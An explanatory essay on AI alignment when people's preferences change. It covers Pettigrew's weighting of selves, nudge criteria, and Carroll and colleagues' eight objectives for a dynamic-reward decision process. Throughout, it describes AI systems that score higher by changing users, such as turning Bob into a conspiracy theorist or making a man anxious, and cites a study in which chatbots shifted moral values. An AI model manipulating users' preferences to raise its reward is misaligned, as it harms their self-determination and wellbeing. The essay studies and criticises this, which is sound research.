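In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future values. Pettigrew had spent over a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might make time with friends seem more or less important.

In one of the book's examples, Aneri can become a conservation officer or train for the police. Conservation suits her present values, while police work would frustrate her now because it leaves little room for self-direction. But she expects police work to lead her to value conformity more, and it would then suit her new values slightly better than conservation suits her present ones.

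Pettigrew's solution is to score each option by a weighted average of the utilities that her different selves assign to it. Say her present self rates conservation at 7 and police work at 4, and her later self, as an officer, would rate police work at 7.5. If her present self has weight w and her later self has weight 1 − w, then:

conservation = 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7

police = 4w + 7.5(1 − w) = 7.5 − 3.5w.

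She should join the police only if w is below 1/7, or about 14%. The news reader rated ten feuds a day at −10 in January and 10 in December, so her total is 10 − 20w. Keeping a mix without feuds would have scored 0 with both selves, so the change is an improvement only if her January self has less than half the weight.

The method makes the disagreement precise but doesn't settle it, because the two selves must use a common scale and someone has to choose w. The January reader may favour 0.9 and the December reader 0.1. Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework is a significant step forward, but they warn that a person who reconsidered the weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans. They also doubt that weights and utilities are separate. The January reader's −10 may already reflect how little she cares about the contentment of a future feud-lover, so giving that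 future self a low weight could count the same attitude twice.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

The same problem arises in public policy. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding any option, for example by placing fruit at eye level in a canteen. Supporters often say that nudges should make people better off as judged by themselves. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates three kinds of case. In the first, people already know what they want and the nudge helps them get it, as a road sign does. In the second, they lack self-control and the nudge helps them exercise it. In the third, people would be content with the results of two or more nudges, or the nudge itself produces the preferences by which they later judge it.

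The criterion works well in the first two kinds of case but gives no unique answer in the third. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, extend the point to life-changing experiences, where people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think comparing people's welfare directly might show which choice is better, though there are serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared.

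Even when later approval gives an answer, it can be a bad guide. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. She wants to wait three months, after which the risk will be gone. But if she conceived now, she would probably love that particular child so much that she would prefer having had them to having had any other. That preference would be sincere and well informed, but still a poor reason not to wait.

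A stricter test, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to Pettigrew's later work on nudging, requires people to judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. Deborah's early pregnancy, the news reader's year, and violin lessons for a child who hates them at first all fail this test.

### A decision process in which the judge can change

Carroll and colleagues formalize these puzzles for AI systems. They start from a standard model called a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the current state, x, and takes an action, a. The action affects which state comes next, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The goal is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

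Their version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, lets the action change the person as well as the world. The next world state and the next evaluative state are drawn from

T(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | xₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

and there is a separate reward function for each θ the person could reach. People can therefore score the same event differently depending on what has happened to them. If no single policy is best by every reachable standard, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

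Their main example is Bob. At each step an AI can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The numbers below come from a case that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. Originally, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and seeing the content at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being left alone at −100 and seeing the content at 100. Over ten steps the totals are:

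| Standard used | AI always leaves Bob alone | AI always shows him the content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Bob's | 100 | −1,000 |
| Changed Bob's | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Whichever standard he has at each step | 100 | 800 |

The last row shows the total of Bob's momentary scores. The first exposure subtracts 100 points and each later one adds 100, so constant exposure totals 100n − 200 over n steps, while leaving him alone totals 10n. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but exposure scores higher over three (100 to 30), and its lead grows with each further step.

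Adding up momentary scores makes sense only if a point means the same to the original Bob and the changed Bob, and nothing in the model guarantees that. If the original Bob hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could score the first exposure much lower, say at −10,000. But the changed Bob could then raise his own scores to outweigh that score, and the original Bob could respond in turn. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

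Maximising the total can even go against a preference both selves share. Suppose the original self scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone gives a total of 50, but influencing them at every step except the last gives 185, because the changed self scores both options higher. This resembles the conflict Bykvist found between what people prefer and what they like.

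Carroll and colleagues use a second example to test whether the original person should always have the final say, as Bob's case might suggest. Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energized she is glad of it and wants more. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people would side with the later Diana. An AI with only the scores to go on must treat Bob and Diana alike, and so will get one of them wrong.

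One answer is that the model leaves out what distinguishes them. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model can express wishes about influence only indirectly, through scores for the AI's actions. It cannot separately represent a meta-preference like that of Pettigrew's Giang, who values seriousness in everything and would like to value it slightly less. If Diana had said in the morning that she wanted to become someone who enjoys exercise, that would be a good reason to nudge her. But many people have never considered the change in question, and those who have may change their minds afterwards.

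### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give such a system. In the table, R(t; θ) is the score that someone in state θ gives to what happens at step t, and Σ adds up the scores over all n steps. As before, θ₀ is the starting state and θₙ the final one. βₜ is the state the person would have reached by step t if the system had done nothing.

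| Objective | What the system maximises | Whose standard counts | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ) | The person at each step | Favours changing people into ones who give higher scores |
| Final reward | Σ R(t; θₙ) | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections; favours changing Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | Σ R(t; θ₀) | The person at the start | Can prevent a change of mind, or cause an unwelcome one |
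| Natural-shifts reward | Σ R(t; βₜ) | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path; can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ), using only policies that leave θ to develop as it would have without the system | The person at each step | Often permits little more than inaction |
| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ) for the current step only | The person now | Misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
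| Privileged reward | Σ R(t; θ*) | One standard, θ*, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it can move the person away from it |
| Pareto unambiguous desirability | No total; the policy must do at least as well as inaction by every standard, and no other such policy may beat it | Every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Real-time reward is close to a numerical version of stepwise endorsement. Final, initial and privileged reward correspond to reflective endorsement by the later, earlier and idealized person, respectively.

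These objectives match the different kinds of preference only roughly. If clicks are treated as revealed preferences, a feed that maximises them over a long period comes closest to real-time reward, and one that maximises only the next click is closer to myopic reward. Stated preferences can support two rival objectives, since a rating at the end of a conversation comes from the later person and an interview before the first conversation comes from the earlier person. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged reward based on idealised preferences. The natural-shifts, constrained and Pareto objectives belong with proposals to limit a system's influence, because all three use life without the system as a baseline.

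It can be hard to tell which objective a real system has. Developers often train chatbots on people's comparisons of complete replies. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because the reader judges after the whole reply has had its effect, but resembles myopic reward if each reply counts as a step. Both resemblances depend on simplifying assumptions. In practice, developers combine judgements from many people in many states of mind, which may produce a privileged standard that nobody deliberately chose.

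A system can also look more short-sighted than it is. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by how much viewing it was expected to produce over the whole session. Such a system makes one choice at a time, but its predictions depend on what the viewer and the system will do next. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly retrains such a system on the resulting viewing, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will approach the policy that is best over the long run.

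### The would-be poet

Initial reward isn't enough to prevent manipulation, although it looks like the safest way to do so because a system gains nothing by changing the standard it has to meet. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's poet to show why. Their Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it won't make him happy, but he never gets started. An AI serving his initial preferences encourages him to write. Once he is living as a poet, he hates it and scores the life at −10 at every step. The AI keeps encouraging him because only his original ambition counts.

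The AI changes Derek's preferences without setting out to, because living the life he wanted turns him against it. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had left him alone. Under final reward, however, the AI encourages him until the last step and then stops, so that his old ambition returns in time for him to approve of the whole thing.

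In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI that serves his initial preference can succeed by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. His score rises from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but it is −5 by his new one because he is worried and still missing his target.

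Initial reward can also lock people in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he recovers anyway, it will turn him back into one. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he may want to stay as he is.

Carroll and colleagues judge each objective in each example. Leaving aside privileged standards chosen to suit the case, they find that only the constrained and Pareto objectives give acceptable results for both Bob and Derek, because under these the AI leaves both men alone. They acknowledge that readers may disagree. Derek said he wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, so someone who takes that seriously could say the AI did what he asked.

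### Why long horizons favour changing people

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, so the problem with real-time reward does not depend on Bob's particular numbers. The result covers deterministic cases with finitely many states of the world and two possible evaluative states, where the person begins in the first and can never return to it after leaving. Suppose the system can sustain a higher average score per step after the person has changed than it ever could without changing them. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person.

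The reason is that changing someone has a limited cost, while the benefit keeps accumulating. If the change costs 1,000 points and raises every later score by 1, it pays for itself after 1,000 steps. An assistant that someone consults 20 times a day would reach that point in 50 days. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who recovers whenever the AI leaves him alone, but the same arithmetic applies.)

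The theorem shows which policy scores highest, but not that a system trained in practice would find it. It also doesn't imply that the change would be bad. A tutor who turns a bored pupil into an enthusiastic violinist also accepts low scores at first in return for high ones later. The theorem's conditions are the same for this tutor as for an AI that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so designers who maximise momentary approval over long periods cannot count on getting only good changes.

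### Giving every self a veto

The last objective in the table, Pareto unambiguous desirability, avoids choosing which self's judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues describe it as a generalization of Pettigrew's before-and-after test. A policy is acceptable only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among acceptable policies, the system must choose one that it could not improve by any self's standard without making it worse by another's.

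In some cases this permits real help. Suppose Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but both the present Taylor and the Taylor in either career would prefer either one to remaining stuck. The AI may therefore encourage either career, though the rule doesn't determine which one it should encourage.

In Bob's case it permits nothing, because the original Bob prefers inaction to any exposure and so vetoes every policy that includes some. Diana's tired self likewise vetoes the nudge to exercise.

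The rule also gives a veto to selves that the person could become but never will. If the app could turn the news reader into someone who hates council reports, that possible reader can veto adding a council report today. A more persuasive system could produce more such selves, so it tends to have fewer permitted actions.

Kanwal and Tran slightly overstate their case when they argue that the rule makes alignment trivial because inaction always passes. Inaction always passes the first part of the test, since it is never worse than itself, but in Taylor's case it fails the second part because both careers are better. Their practical worry is still reasonable, since few changes to a person's values would please every self that a capable system could produce.

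Applying the rule also requires knowing what inaction means. For Bob it means not showing him the content. For a news feed it could mean an empty page, the latest stories in chronological order, or the January mix, and the choice affects what each self compares. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and think designers should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is hardest to define.

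### Acceptable trade-offs without a best answer

Carroll and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI systems can help people whose preferences change. They point out that people help one another without a theory of whose preferences should count, and that societies make collective decisions despite proofs that no voting system is perfect. An AI might likewise make trade-offs that people find acceptable, even if no policy is uniquely best. Being cautious may lead designers to favour inaction, but if they instead decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, they may get it wrong. If a system has no way to help that a person's earlier and later selves would all welcome, Carroll and colleagues suggest reconsidering whether to build it.

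This is a sensible reply, but someone also has to decide what counts as "acceptable". A friend who encourages Diana to exercise can see when she is annoyed and apologise, and risks losing the friendship by pushing too hard. A company makes the same trade-off for millions of people it doesn't know, and it may profit from deciding one way.

Later work has mostly added considerations without giving a rule for choosing between the selves. Under Kanwal and Tran's test of reflective endorsement, the final self still decides. Keswani and colleagues argue that users would have less reason to trust a system that ignored legitimate changes in their moral preferences. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) treats the trade-off between present and future selves as one dilemma and the protection of self-determination as another. On that view, even if the January and December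 readers were weighted fairly, it would still be unclear whether the December reader's values were authentically her own.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers the problem in populations rather than individuals. It argues that personalized assistants target a user's currently inferred preferences and so fail to account for changes in the user or society. It examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, social networks and differences between people. In a society, those who later judge a choice may include people who had no part in making it. If assistants hold one generation to its early opinions, the next may grow up with norms that would otherwise have changed.

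A person's earlier and later selves may come to disagree in less than a year. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes experiments in which short conversations with a persuasive chatbot caused lasting shifts in people's moral judgements in the intended direction. The conversations were meant to make some participants' judgements stricter and others' more lenient. If a developer then asked participants to rate the chatbot's moral advice, they might well use the standard it had just given them.
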